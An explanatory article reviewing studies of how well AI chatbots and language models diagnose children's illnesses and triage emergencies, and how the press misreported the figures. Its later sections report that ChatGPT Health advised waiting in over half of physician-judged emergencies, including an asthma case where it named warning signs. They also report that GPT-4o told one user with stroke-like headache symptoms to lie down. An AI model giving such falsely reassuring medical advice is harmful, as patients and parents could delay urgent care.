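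The Hill's *ChatGPT incorrectly diagnosed more than 8 in 10 pediatric case studies* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the chatbot was "not able to identify some relationships", such as the one between autism and vitamin deficiencies. One case is weak evidence for that. GPT-3.5 might have explained the link correctly if asked about autism and scurvy, and still failed to use it when autism was one detail among many. In a comparable case, a 15-year-old girl with unexplained pressure on the brain, ChatGPT correctly named Addison's disease, a rare disorder of the adrenal glands that occasionally causes such pressure.

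### First answer or whole list?

The 17% is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's first choice is right. The researchers also checked ChatGPT's differential, its list of possible diagnoses, and Medical Dialogues reports that 36% of the final diagnoses in the case reports appeared there. By that wording, the figure is 36% of all 100 cases. (If it were 36% of the 83 wrong answers, the right disease would have been on about 47 lists.) Assuming that every correct final answer was also on its list, ChatGPT listed the right disease in 19 other cases but gave a different final answer.

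A parent who wants ideas to take to a specialist cares more about how often ChatGPT's list included the right disease (36%) than how often its diagnosis was correct (17%). Even so, nearly two-thirds of its lists left out the right disease.

GPT-4, a newer model, had already scored higher on a similar test of mostly adult cases. *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge* (Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman, 2023) tested it on 70 cases from NEJM's clinicopathologic conferences, a series of difficult hospital cases with a final pathological diagnosis. The researchers had excluded ten others, four because they were not diagnostic puzzles and six because they were too long. They gave GPT-4 the text of each case up to the discussing doctor's first response and asked for a list of possible diagnoses, ranked by probability. GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis first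 in 27 cases (39%) and included it anywhere in the list in 45 (64%).

The lists averaged nine entries, so GPT-4 produced about 13 wrong suggestions for every right one. But the right diagnosis, when listed, appeared in position 2.5 on average, so a reader starting from the top would usually have found it early.

Scoring such answers takes judgement. Kanjee and his colleagues also rated each list from 0 to 5 for quality, and the two main scorers gave the same rating in only 66% of cases. One list headed by Lyme carditis got a 4, although it didn't mention *Listeria*, the bacteria that had infected the patient's heart. Barile's scorers had the same difficulty deciding whether an answer was wrong or merely incomplete.

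The two studies used different models, so the gap between the 39% and the 17% may have nothing to do with the patients' age. Some journalists still concluded from it that ChatGPT was worse with children. The tech site Ars Technica, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Bombs Test On Diagnosing Kids' Medical Cases With 83% Error Rate*, called it "especially bad with kids".

*Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid for complex medical cases* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024) allows a better comparison because it tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 75 later cases from the series that Kanjee had used.

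| Study | Model | Cases | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barile and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 100 paediatric case challenges | 17% | 36% |
| Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 75 NEJM hospital cases | 20% | 48% |
| Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues | GPT-4 | The same 75 | 22% | 68% |
| Kanjee and colleagues | GPT-4 | 70 NEJM hospital cases | 39% | 64% |

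GPT-3.5 put the right diagnosis first about as often for these patients as for Barile's children. Its lists were better for these patients, but the prompt had asked for a thorough list, and a 12-point gap could be chance with samples of this size. The 83% error rate isn't good evidence that children are harder for a model to diagnose, though they may well be.

The two GPT-4 rows also differ by 17 points on the first answer, even though the model and journal series were the same. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the prompts also differed, and Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues removed text that referred to figures or tables. If such details can change a score that much, one study's percentage is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

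### How case challenges differ from ordinary practice

Journals choose case challenges because they are hard or instructive. TechHQ's *ChatGPT inaccurately diagnoses pediatric medical cases in over 80% of cases* describes them as puzzles set for physicians "with limited or unconventional information". A child's ear infection would become one only if it developed in a very unusual way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one child in 100 who sees a paediatrician has an illness as puzzling as these, and that a model correctly diagnoses 17% of the puzzles and 90% of everything else. Its overall accuracy is

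0.01 × 17% + 0.99 × 90% ≈ 89%

The model's overall accuracy drops to about 60% if it gets only 60% of the ordinary cases right, but rises by less than one point if it solves every puzzle. We can therefore infer almost nothing from Barile's result about a model's accuracy on everyday childhood illness.

Early models did much better on easier cases. *Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department* cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT-3 included the right diagnosis in 93.3% of its lists for common clinical scenarios, although physicians were better at ranking the candidates. Rutledge, who works for the telehealth company HealthTap, found that GPT-4 had the right diagnosis in its top three for all 45 of his more common scenarios. These scenarios described common illnesses in tidy written summaries, which probably helped.

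*Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's test performance and clinical diagnostic accuracy* tested ChatGPT on 63 diseases, each presented once as a standard exam-style description and once as a published case report. ChatGPT correctly diagnosed 54 from the exam-style descriptions (85.7%) and 47 from the case reports (74.6%). The diseases were the same in both sets, so the difference probably arises because real cases are messier or less typical.

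A model that is good at diagnostic puzzles may also be poorly suited to ordinary illness. Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was more likely to list the correct disease when researchers had written more about it. When a disease had ten times as many papers in PubMed, the main database of medical research, the odds were 1.4 times as high, enough to raise a 48% chance to about 56%. The model did slightly worse on more common diseases. This may be partly because the journal includes a common disease in the series mainly when it looks unusual.

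The prompt can also push a model towards rare diseases. Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues tried three prompts, and the model most often listed the right diagnosis first when the prompt said to include rare diagnoses if they were the best explanation. That instruction is sensible for NEJM's diagnostic puzzles but could be unhelpful to a parent asking about a cough.

Children who have gone a long time without a diagnosis are more like Barile's cases, but the test was still easier than real life in one way. A doctor who already knows the diagnosis writes up the history in a case challenge. The text usually includes the findings that matter, in medical language, and leaves out much of the irrelevant detail. An undiagnosed child's records may lack the decisive test, as Alex's may have, and a parent's account may leave out the important detail.

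The researchers also didn't measure harm. They scored all 72 incorrect answers alike, whether the mistake would have led to one unnecessary blood test or kept a dangerously ill child at home. No parents took part, so the study couldn't show what anyone would have done after reading the answers.

### Would a different design have changed the result?

GPT-4 had been available to paying users for more than nine months when the paper came out. Testing GPT-3.5 was still reasonable, because it was free and probably the version most parents were using. GPT-4 would likely have scored higher, though perhaps mainly on the lists of possible diagnoses. On Ríos-Hoyo's 75 cases, it scored only two points higher than GPT-3.5 on the first answer but 20 points higher on the list. Researchers have since tested newer models on children's cases, including in a comparison with clinicians that Contemporary Pediatrics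 (2026) reported.

Pasting only the text probably lowered the score as well. Many case challenges include a photograph or a scan, and a written description of a rash conveys much less than a picture of it. Kanjee and his colleagues acknowledge that their own prompts left out some important diagnostic information and that GPT-4 would probably have done better with it.

Several commenters on Slashdot complained that the study had no human comparison. Testing physicians on the same cases would have changed how bad the chatbot's 17% accuracy looks. The doctors in the case reports score 100% by definition because their diagnoses are the answer key, and they could examine the patients and order more tests. A paediatrician given only the pasted text would surely have missed some of the 100 diagnoses, but nobody knows how many.

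Doctors do miss many puzzles of this kind. Eriksen, Möller and Ryg gave GPT-4 a different set of case challenges and compared it with medical-journal readers who voted online. GPT-4 got 57% right. Hagen's *GPT-4 outperformed 99.98% of simulated human readers in diagnosing complex clinical cases* gives GPT-4's score as 52.7% on 38 cases and the readers' as 36%. The readers chose from a short list of options, which is easier than naming a disease unprompted. On Rutledge's unpublished hard cases, GPT-4 had the right diagnosis in its top six 61.1% of the time, against an earlier figure of 49.1% for physicians. These results don't show how GPT-3.5 compared with paediatricians, but they do mean we can't assume a doctor would have avoided all the errors counted in the 83% rate.

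The researchers appear to have asked about each case once, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues ran every case four times and measured how consistently each model ranked the right diagnosis, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.5 is poor. GPT-4 scored 0.65 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.37. In a second run of Barile's test, the chatbot might therefore have solved a partly different set of cases. The total could have moved either way, but probably not by much, because lucky and unlucky answers tend to balance out over 100 cases. Pooling several runs would have raised the 36% but also made the lists of diagnoses longer. Over four runs, GPT-3.5 produced an average of 30 different diagnoses per case.

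ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, so it may have included many of Barile's cases and their solutions, which would have inflated its score. The evidence suggests that this made little difference. Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues used only cases published after that date, and GPT-3.5 scored 20%, about the same as the 17% in Barile's study. *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's test performance* also found no difference between older and newer case reports, but it had only nine newer ones, too few to detect anything but a large effect. A model that had memorised the answers should also have scored much higher than 17%.

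### What the press got wrong

Several reports named the wrong model. Techzine's *ChatGPT is a bad doctor, but that shouldn't surprise anyone* says the researchers tested ChatGPT "in its GPT-4 guise", and the Ars Technica passage on Slashdot also refers to version 4. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *ChatGPT misdiagnosed 8 in 10 pediatric cases, study warns* (2024), lists both 3.5 and 4. Readers of these reports would have thought that OpenAI's best model at the time had failed, although nobody had tested it on these cases.

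Medical Xpress' *ChatGPT found to have very low success rate in diagnosing pediatric case* (2024) gets the scoring wrong. It counts the 11 incomplete answers among the 17 correct ones, which would leave only six fully correct. It also calls the cases random, which could lead readers to think they were typical of the patients seen on an ordinary day.

More often, reports gave the right number but left out what kind of cases it came from. Live Science's headline tells parents who want to ask ChatGPT about "your kid's symptoms" that it is right only 17% of the time, although the article explains that the figure came from case challenges. In the medical literature, the survey paper *ChatGPT Use Among Pediatric Health Care Providers* also cites "a diagnostic error rate of 83% in pediatric cases" without mentioning case challenges. A doctor who read only that sentence could reasonably assume that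 the figure covered ordinary complaints such as earache.

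## How well do newer models diagnose children's cases?

GPT-3.5 named the right disease first in 17% of Barile's case challenges. Later models did far better on written summaries of children's cases from two hospitals, and the best of them outscored paediatricians who read the same summaries. These models did badly when researchers gave them X-rays. Children whose illness specialists have already failed to explain are even harder to diagnose, and the largest test on such cases led to a diagnosis for about one patient in 20.

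### Fifty cases from Barcelona

Launes and colleagues, at the Sant Joan de Déu children's hospital in Barcelona, compared four models with 78 clinicians in a March 2026 paper in *Pediatric Investigation*. The team had tried one of the models on the same cases two years earlier. *Evaluation of the Clinical Utility of DxGPT* (Alvarez-Estape, Cano and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, describes the method of that earlier study.

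The researchers chose 50 patients with confirmed diagnoses from the hospital's records, half with common conditions and half with rare diseases. They wrote a summary of each case, giving the child's age and sex, symptoms, past illnesses, physical examination and any test results that came back within 72 hours. For 20 cases they also wrote a longer version with further blood tests or scan reports, for a total of 70 scenarios. Each clinician reviewed three cases and listed a main diagnosis and up to four alternatives for each. Each model answered every scenario three times.

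Contemporary Pediatrics' *AI tools enhance pediatric diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the clinicians' top-1 accuracy as 48.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that generates lengthy reasoning before it answers, reached 60%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 59%. Their top-5 accuracies were 78.1% and 77.6%. The clinicians' top-5 accuracy was 65% in the 2024 preprint, though the final paper may have calculated it differently. GPT-4o came in the middle, and DxGPT, a free diagnostic website that the non-profit Foundation 29 built on GPT-4, came last of the four models, even though people from Foundation 29 were among the authors.

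In the preprint, DxGPT, which used GPT-4, had a top-5 accuracy of 60%, slightly below the clinicians'. OpenAI released o1-preview about 15 months after that version of GPT-4, and it scored 18 points higher. Testing both models on the same cases gives an unusually clear measure of progress. The models are also unlikely to have seen the answers in training, because the cases came from hospital files rather than journals.

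The newer models gained most on rare diseases. In 2024, DxGPT and the clinicians each listed the right rare disease about half the time. In the 2026 results, o1-preview ranked the right disease first in 50% of rare cases, and its odds of listing it in the top five were six times the clinicians'. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so six times the odds doesn't mean six times as many correct diagnoses. If clinicians are right half the time, for example, a model can at most double their number of correct diagnoses.

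The test was easier than a real consultation in some ways. Five paediatricians who knew the diagnosis checked that each summary contained enough information to reach it, and added details from later visits if it didn't. Half the patients had rare diseases, a far higher share than in an ordinary clinic, so a model that leaned towards rare diseases had an advantage. The clinicians, however, could not examine the child or ask questions, which is much of what they are trained to do.

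More information also helped the clinicians. For the 20 children with both a short and a longer case summary, their top-5 accuracy rose from 52% on the short one to 69% on the longer one, about as much as the models had improved over two generations. DxGPT improved too, but by an amount that could have been chance. An illness may therefore stay unexplained because of a missing test, whichever model the parent uses.

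DxGPT's lists changed from one run to the next. The preprint measured the overlap between lists by dividing the number of diagnoses they shared by the number of different diagnoses across them. The median was 0.67, equivalent to two lists of five sharing four diagnoses. But the changes added or removed the right diagnosis in fewer than 5% of cases.

### Emergency visits on paper

A children's hospital in Turin ran a similar comparison in 2024, reported in *Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department*. Two investigators turned the records of 80 emergency department visits into written vignettes with the history, examination and vital signs but no laboratory results. Five models and 23 doctors gave a main diagnosis and two alternatives for each vignette. A correct main diagnosis earned one point, a correct alternative earned 0.75, and less precise answers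 earned 0.5 or 0.25.

ChatGPT-4o scored 72.5 out of 80 and was completely wrong on only four cases. The hospital's emergency paediatricians averaged about 61, and its paediatric residents averaged 64. Residents in general emergency medicine, who see fewer children, averaged about 44. ChatGPT-4o's lead over the emergency paediatricians was clearest in the 20 hardest cases.

Scores varied widely between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 62.75, about the same as the paediatricians. ChatGPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the two versions that anyone with an account could use freely at the time, scored below 57, and the small open model Llama-3-8B scored 33.75. Parents who read that "ChatGPT" had beaten emergency doctors might well have been using the weaker ChatGPT-4o mini.

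The investigators excluded injuries and cases diagnosed mainly through tests, which suited a text-based comparison. They also barred the doctors from looking anything up or consulting colleagues. The same two people wrote the vignettes and marked the answers, which leaves some room for bias. More importantly for parents, the investigators scored only the diagnosis, not the advice on how soon to seek care. If the correct diagnosis was appendicitis, a model that listed it second would score 0.75 whether or not it would have advised taking the child to hospital.

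### What the 94.3% figure counts

The highest figure from Barcelona, 94.3%, combines the results of clinicians and a model that worked on the cases separately. According to AlphaGalileo's *Pediatric Investigation Study Finds AI and Clinicians Together Improve Pediatric Diagnosis*, the researchers compared the finished lists afterwards and counted a diagnosis as found if it appeared in the top five of either the clinicians or the model's runs. They called this the union. Contemporary Pediatrics attributes the figure to AI tools "used in conjunction with human expertise", which sounds as if the doctors and the model had worked together.

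Several clinicians also read each case. The preprint reports 328 responses to the 70 scenarios, or nearly five per scenario. In eight scenarios, neither DxGPT nor any clinician found the diagnosis, and in three more only DxGPT did. At least one clinician was therefore right in the other 59, which is 84.3%. Contemporary Pediatrics puts the union 10% above the clinicians alone, and 84.3% plus ten points is exactly 94.3%. So the "clinicians" in the union were almost certainly everyone who had read the case:

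| Whose top-five lists count | Scenarios with the right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| One clinician, on average | 65% |
| Any clinician who read the case | 84.3% |
| Any of those clinicians, or any of the model's three runs | 94.3% |

About two-thirds of the rise from 65% to 94.3% comes from asking more doctors. The model adds the other ten percentage points, which are still useful because they represent diagnoses that four or five clinicians all missed. But the combined lists could contain nearly 40 diagnoses before anyone removed duplicates, and somebody would have to choose among them.

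The accuracy of a doctor working with the model would be

final accuracy = share of cases with the right diagnosis on the combined list × how often the doctor then picks it

The union measures only the first quantity. If doctors picked the right name 60% of the time, the pair would reach about 57%, slightly worse than o1-preview's first answer alone. Doctors would have to pick correctly in about 64% of cases to match it. According to AlphaGalileo, the study did not evaluate doctors and a model working together in real time.

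Doctors may also choose badly because the model influences them. Spichak (2026), in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, cites a study by Aranzazu Viñas of the University of the Basque Country, which suggests that doctors keep trusting an AI's judgement even after new clinical information shows it is wrong. Viñas thinks such errors may be especially hard to spot in rare diseases, where there is little evidence. In the Barcelona study, the clinicians wrote their lists without seeing the model's, so the model could not have misled them. In practice, a doctor who sees the model's list could drop a correct diagnosis as well as add one.

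### Scan reports and X-rays

Hofmann could give ChatGPT only the text of Alex's MRI report. Many chatbots now also accept images, so a parent can upload the scan itself. The evidence so far suggests that giving them the report works much better.

*Accuracy of large language models in generating differential diagnosis from clinical presentation* (Jung, Phillipi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on written descriptions of the images from 164 cases in a paediatric radiology textbook. The researchers removed the names of classic signs that would have given the answer away. In one version the models got only the description, and in the other they also got a sentence with the child's age, sex and relevant history.

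| Model (August 2024) | Top-1 accuracy, description only | Top-1 accuracy, description and history |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4V | 56.1% | 64.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.6% | 64.6% |

Claude got 26 more cases right when given one sentence of history. Its accuracy rose most in stomach and bowel cases, from 57.7% to 88.5%. Gemini's overall gain was small enough to be chance, and it did worse with the history in bone and muscle cases. A parent who pastes in a report without describing the child may still be leaving out useful information. Scores on real reports would probably be lower, because the textbook could have been in the models' training data and the researchers excluded cases whose final diagnosis wasn't among the book's top three.

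The results were much worse with images. Gillette, Lu and Heston (2025), in *Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level*, gave ChatGPT o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 the chest X-rays of 44 children aged one to five. The models had to say in one word whether each X-ray showed bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia or nothing abnormal. They read every X-ray twice and were right on average 31% of the time, compared with the 33% the researchers expected from guessing.

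The comparison with chance is too harsh, because a model got credit for an X-ray only if it was right on both readings. A program that guessed at random each time would be right twice for 11% of the X-rays. The models gave the same answer twice for 60% of the X-rays, and a program that guessed but repeated itself that often would score 20%. So the models probably did somewhat better than guessing. Claude, the best of the four, was right both times for 45% of the X-rays, but the differences between the models could be due to chance.

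The model called only 16% of the normal X-rays "normal" on both readings and reported pneumonia at least once for the other 84%. In an earlier study that Gillette and his colleagues cite, four radiologists correctly recognised between 81% and 95% of children's normal X-rays. Those radiologists recognised only 15% to 21% of viral pneumonias, so part of the test was hard for anyone, but telling a healthy chest from a sick one was not the hard part.

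Models could do better or worse on a parent's upload than they did in this test. The prompt described each child as "a pediatric patient with suspected pneumonia", which may have made the models less likely to answer "normal", and the one-word limit kept them from explaining their answers. They also had no patient history, which Jung's results suggest can help a good deal. But experts had selected the test X-rays for quality, while a parent may photograph a screen at an angle.

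Across the studies, the models' diagnostic accuracy varies clearly with the type of input, though no study tested the same model on the same children's cases using every type.

| Source | What the models received | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporary Pediatrics | Hospital summary with examination and early tests | Right first in 60% |
| *Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department* | Emergency visit written up by doctors, no laboratory tests | 72.5 points out of 80 |
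| Jung and colleagues | A radiologist's description and a sentence of history | Right first in 80.5% |
| Gillette and colleagues | A chest X-ray and no history | Right twice in 45% |

The scores are not comparable, since the X-ray models chose from three options and the others had to name a disease unprompted, but that should have made the X-ray test easier. The models given the three sets of written cases had an advantage, because a trained person had already examined the child or the image and described the findings, such as a wheeze or a shadow on the lung. Parents can pass on such findings when a letter or report contains them, but they can seldom produce them on their own.

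### The 376 unsolved cases

The study most relevant to children nobody can diagnose appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2026. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI used o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model that reasons at length and searches the literature, to re-examine 376 cases that earlier analysis had not solved. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) reports that this led to 18 diagnoses.

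| Patients | Unsolved cases | Diagnoses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% |

Two of the 18 patients had died suddenly, and ABC News reports that many of the others are now adults. One of them, Kyra, first showed muscle weakness at nine and learned the cause about a week before she turned 28. Without the sudden deaths, the share of solved cases is 16 out of 176, or 9%. Others had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but the Boston team's records didn't include them. The remaining 11 were new.

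The model received very different material from what a parent types. A person's genome differs from the standard reference in millions of places, and most of those differences are harmless. The team filtered them to a table of usually 1,000 to 10,000 variants rare enough to matter. The table gave each variant's likely effect on the protein, its classification in a public database and how reliable the reading was. Most cases also included both parents' data, which can show whether a variant is new in the child. The researchers described the patient's symptoms in standard medical codes and sometimes added clinicians' notes.

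The model had to propose the genetic explanation that best fitted the symptoms and give its evidence. At least two members of the team then reviewed each candidate under the rules clinical laboratories use. A finding counted as a diagnosis only after experts judged the variant disease-causing, a certified laboratory confirmed it and the clinical team told the family.

In one early psychosis case, the model connected a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 with the child's heart, immune and developmental problems, and suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing. The table listed no such deletion, but further sequencing confirmed it. Other successes were simpler. Catherine Brownstein, one of the researchers, says in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recorded discussion of the study, that sometimes the answer was a known harmful variant in a gene that nobody had linked to the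 symptoms when the case first came in.

Those simpler cases make it hard to tell how much the model added. Scientific knowledge had advanced since the first analysis, so anyone who looked again would have found some of the answers. OpenAI notes that other studies of heavily reviewed cases also report single-digit gains from reanalysis. This study had no comparison group of cases that experts re-examined without the model. The model's clearest advantage was probably speed. ABC News reports that it took six to ten minutes per case, while Brownstein describes spending hours on a variant before ruling it out.

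### How many suggestions were wrong?

The researchers did not measure how much work the false leads caused. In the recorded discussion, Alan Beggs, who directs the Boston centre, said the model usually suggested between two and half a dozen possibilities per case, and sometimes none was right. If that range held for all 376 cases, the team received about 750 to 2,250 suggestions for 18 diagnoses, or about 40 to 125 for each one. The team is still investigating several of the other suggestions, so some may turn out to be right.

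This trade-off is good for a geneticist, who would otherwise have to review thousands of variants, but it would be bad for a family that took each suggestion as a possible answer and worried about it for a month.

The model had done far better on cases with known answers. It found the correct gene and variant on both attempts in 48 of 51 mixed cases (94%), and the correct diagnosis on both attempts in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. Its success rate on the unsolved cases was under 5%. The team had refined its instructions to the model on solved cases, which slightly inflates the 94% figure. Selection explains much more of the gap, because a solved case must have contained enough information for somebody to solve it, while an unsolved case may have no known cause, or a cause that the test couldn't detect.

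The same applies to Barcelona and Turin, where every patient had a diagnosis. For a child who has been through years of tests, the success rate is probably nearer to Boston's than to the 60% for hospital summaries. How much nearer is uncertain for two reasons. Many of Boston's patients had been through more specialist review than most undiagnosed children ever get, and the model looked only for genetic causes, so it would have missed Alex's tethered cord, which would not have shown up in a table of variants.

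### Why a parent's chat is a different task

In the Boston study, a wrong suggestion took up some of an expert's time but never reached the family, whereas a parent using a chatbot reads every suggestion without a laboratory checking it first. A further test could also often settle the Boston team's question, but many of the conditions a chatbot lists for headaches or tiredness have no such test.

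The experts also knew what the model tended to get wrong. Suyash Shringarpure, the OpenAI researcher on the study, explains in the discussion that early versions accepted variants from stretches of DNA that the sequencing machine had read too few times. Such variants are often errors. The team noticed the pattern and added a warning to the instructions. A parent with a raw genetic file would be unlikely to notice the same mistake, and the answer could look as well supported as a correct one.

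Eaton came closer to the Boston method than most parents could, because she had her daughter's genome sequence and a laboratory to check ChatGPT's suggestions. OpenAI says the research is not evidence that patients or clinicians should use its models to diagnose disease.

Other software may also suit the task better than a chatbot. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) found in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* that language models still trailed traditional decision-support tools for rare diseases, though the comparison was not limited to children. A children's hospital in Ontario uses an algorithm called ThinkRare to search its records for children who may need a rare-disease specialist. Spichak reports that it has led to 21 new diagnoses. ThinkRare doesn't name a disease, so it can't give a family a wrong diagnosis, but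 it can still lead to tests that find nothing.

### Which models and which children are missing?

None of these studies tested a model from 2026. The newest models tested, in the X-ray and genetics studies, date from the first half of 2025, and the Barcelona and Turin studies used older ones. Companies have since released much stronger models, and OpenAI points out that the Boston results don't cover its newer systems. None of the studies reran Barile's 100 cases, so we can't say what the 17% would be now.

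A current model would very likely beat 60% on the Barcelona summaries, given how much o1-preview improved on GPT-4 with the same cases. Image reading may have improved too, but the evidence is weaker, since a 2025 model that reasoned as well as o3 got only 27% of the X-rays right both times it read them. Accuracy should improve least on cases that lack the decisive test, where a better model helps mainly if it suggests that test.

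There is little research on how well language models diagnose children of different ages. AJMC's *LLMs Show Promise in Pediatric Care but Need More Safety, Efficacy Research* (2026) summarises a review in *JAMA Network Open* of studies that gave language models written clinical information about children. The search covered January 2020 to July 2025 and found 40 studies, of which 24 concerned support for diagnosis. Only nine of the 40 included children from birth to five. Another 24 did not break down their patients' ages, so they may have included young children but don't show how the models did with them. The evidence on rare diseases has similar gaps, and Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) call it fragmented in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*.

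The Turin study reported scores by difficulty and Jung's study reported them by part of the body, but neither reported them by age. A model could score well overall and still do poorly with infants, who may make up only a small part of the sample.

Splitting the existing samples by age would not help much. If ten of the 50 Barcelona patients were under two and a model diagnosed seven of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 35% to 93%. The model might misdiagnose most children that age or hardly any. To estimate a score of 70% to within nine percentage points, researchers would need about 100 children in that age group alone.

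## What changes when a parent does the typing?

In nearly all the tests so far, someone with medical training prepared the model's input, and researchers graded its output. A parent has to choose what to type and then decide which parts of the reply to act on. A large experiment with adults suggests that people do both badly.

### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Each participant played the patient in up to two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for every scenario,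 and four others had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

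When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users did, but it was more likely to name a relevant condition. It did so in just under half of cases, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. It was also more likely to name the conditions that doctors had listed as red flags. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

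### Where the right answers got lost

The transcripts show two separate losses, the first of them before the model had answered.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the information the model needed, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Participants left out facts like these because they didn't know which ones mattered. They had just read them on the page, so they hadn't forgotten them.

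Two other participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. The researchers treat this as inconsistency, but only the second participant had said the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic sign of such a bleed. A doctor would have asked the first how it began. GPT-4o's advice to the first participant was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck is a warning sign however it starts.

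The second loss, between the conversation and the final answer, was larger. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but in only about a third of final answers, so participants often saw a correct suggestion and didn't use it. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

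This second problem matters more to a parent deciding at night whether to go to hospital, because she has to choose for herself. A parent who wants ideas about a long illness can let a specialist choose from the list.

### Would parents do better?

The participants were adults judging scenarios about adults, and each imagined being the patient. A parent of a small child has a harder task in one respect, because she must notice the symptoms herself, whereas the scenario sheet listed them for the participants. But she knows what is normal for her child and cares much more about the answer than participants who were paid £2.25 to complete a survey. She may also upload letters and test results, as Hofmann and Eaton did with their children's records, instead of summarising them.

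The ten scenarios covered common conditions, such as gallstones and pneumonia, that people can often recognise with a search engine. Bean and colleagues say results might differ for rare diseases.

Newer models might narrow the gap by asking better questions, but researchers can't find that out by having one model question another. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. They also did well on different scenarios than real people did.

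### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues published the first independent safety test of it a month later, also in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the method. The team wrote 60 scenarios in 21 medical specialties, and three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each one. The researchers varied details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care to make 16 versions of each scenario, and collected 960 answers.

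ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in more than half of the cases that physicians had judged to be emergencies. In one asthma scenario, it identified early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* reports that ChatGPT Health also recommended too much care in 64.8% of non-urgent cases, such as by telling a patient with a three-day sore throat to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives error rates of 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies. Those are almost certainly the percentages of cases it triaged correctly, since the same summary gives a 52% under-triage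 rate for emergencies.

In some versions of a scenario, a family member or friend played the symptoms down, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. Epocrates reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift towards less urgent care. At that ratio, if 10% of answers were too relaxed without such a remark, about 57% would be with it.

Remarks like this may be even more common in questions about children. A mother might add that her husband thinks it's only a cold, or that the grandmother has seen this a hundred times. Unlike an adult patient, a toddler can't contradict relatives in the same message, and the person typing may be the one playing down the symptoms.

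The test didn't directly cover parents asking about their children, because the team left paediatric care to future research. An OpenAI spokesperson said in the report carried by Word & Brown that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which is designed for follow-up questions rather than a single reply. The spokesperson also said that only a limited number of users had access and that OpenAI was still working on the product's safety.

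### The repeat on six newer models

An independent repeat of the test gives OpenAI's objection some support. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues ran the 60 original scenarios through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work.

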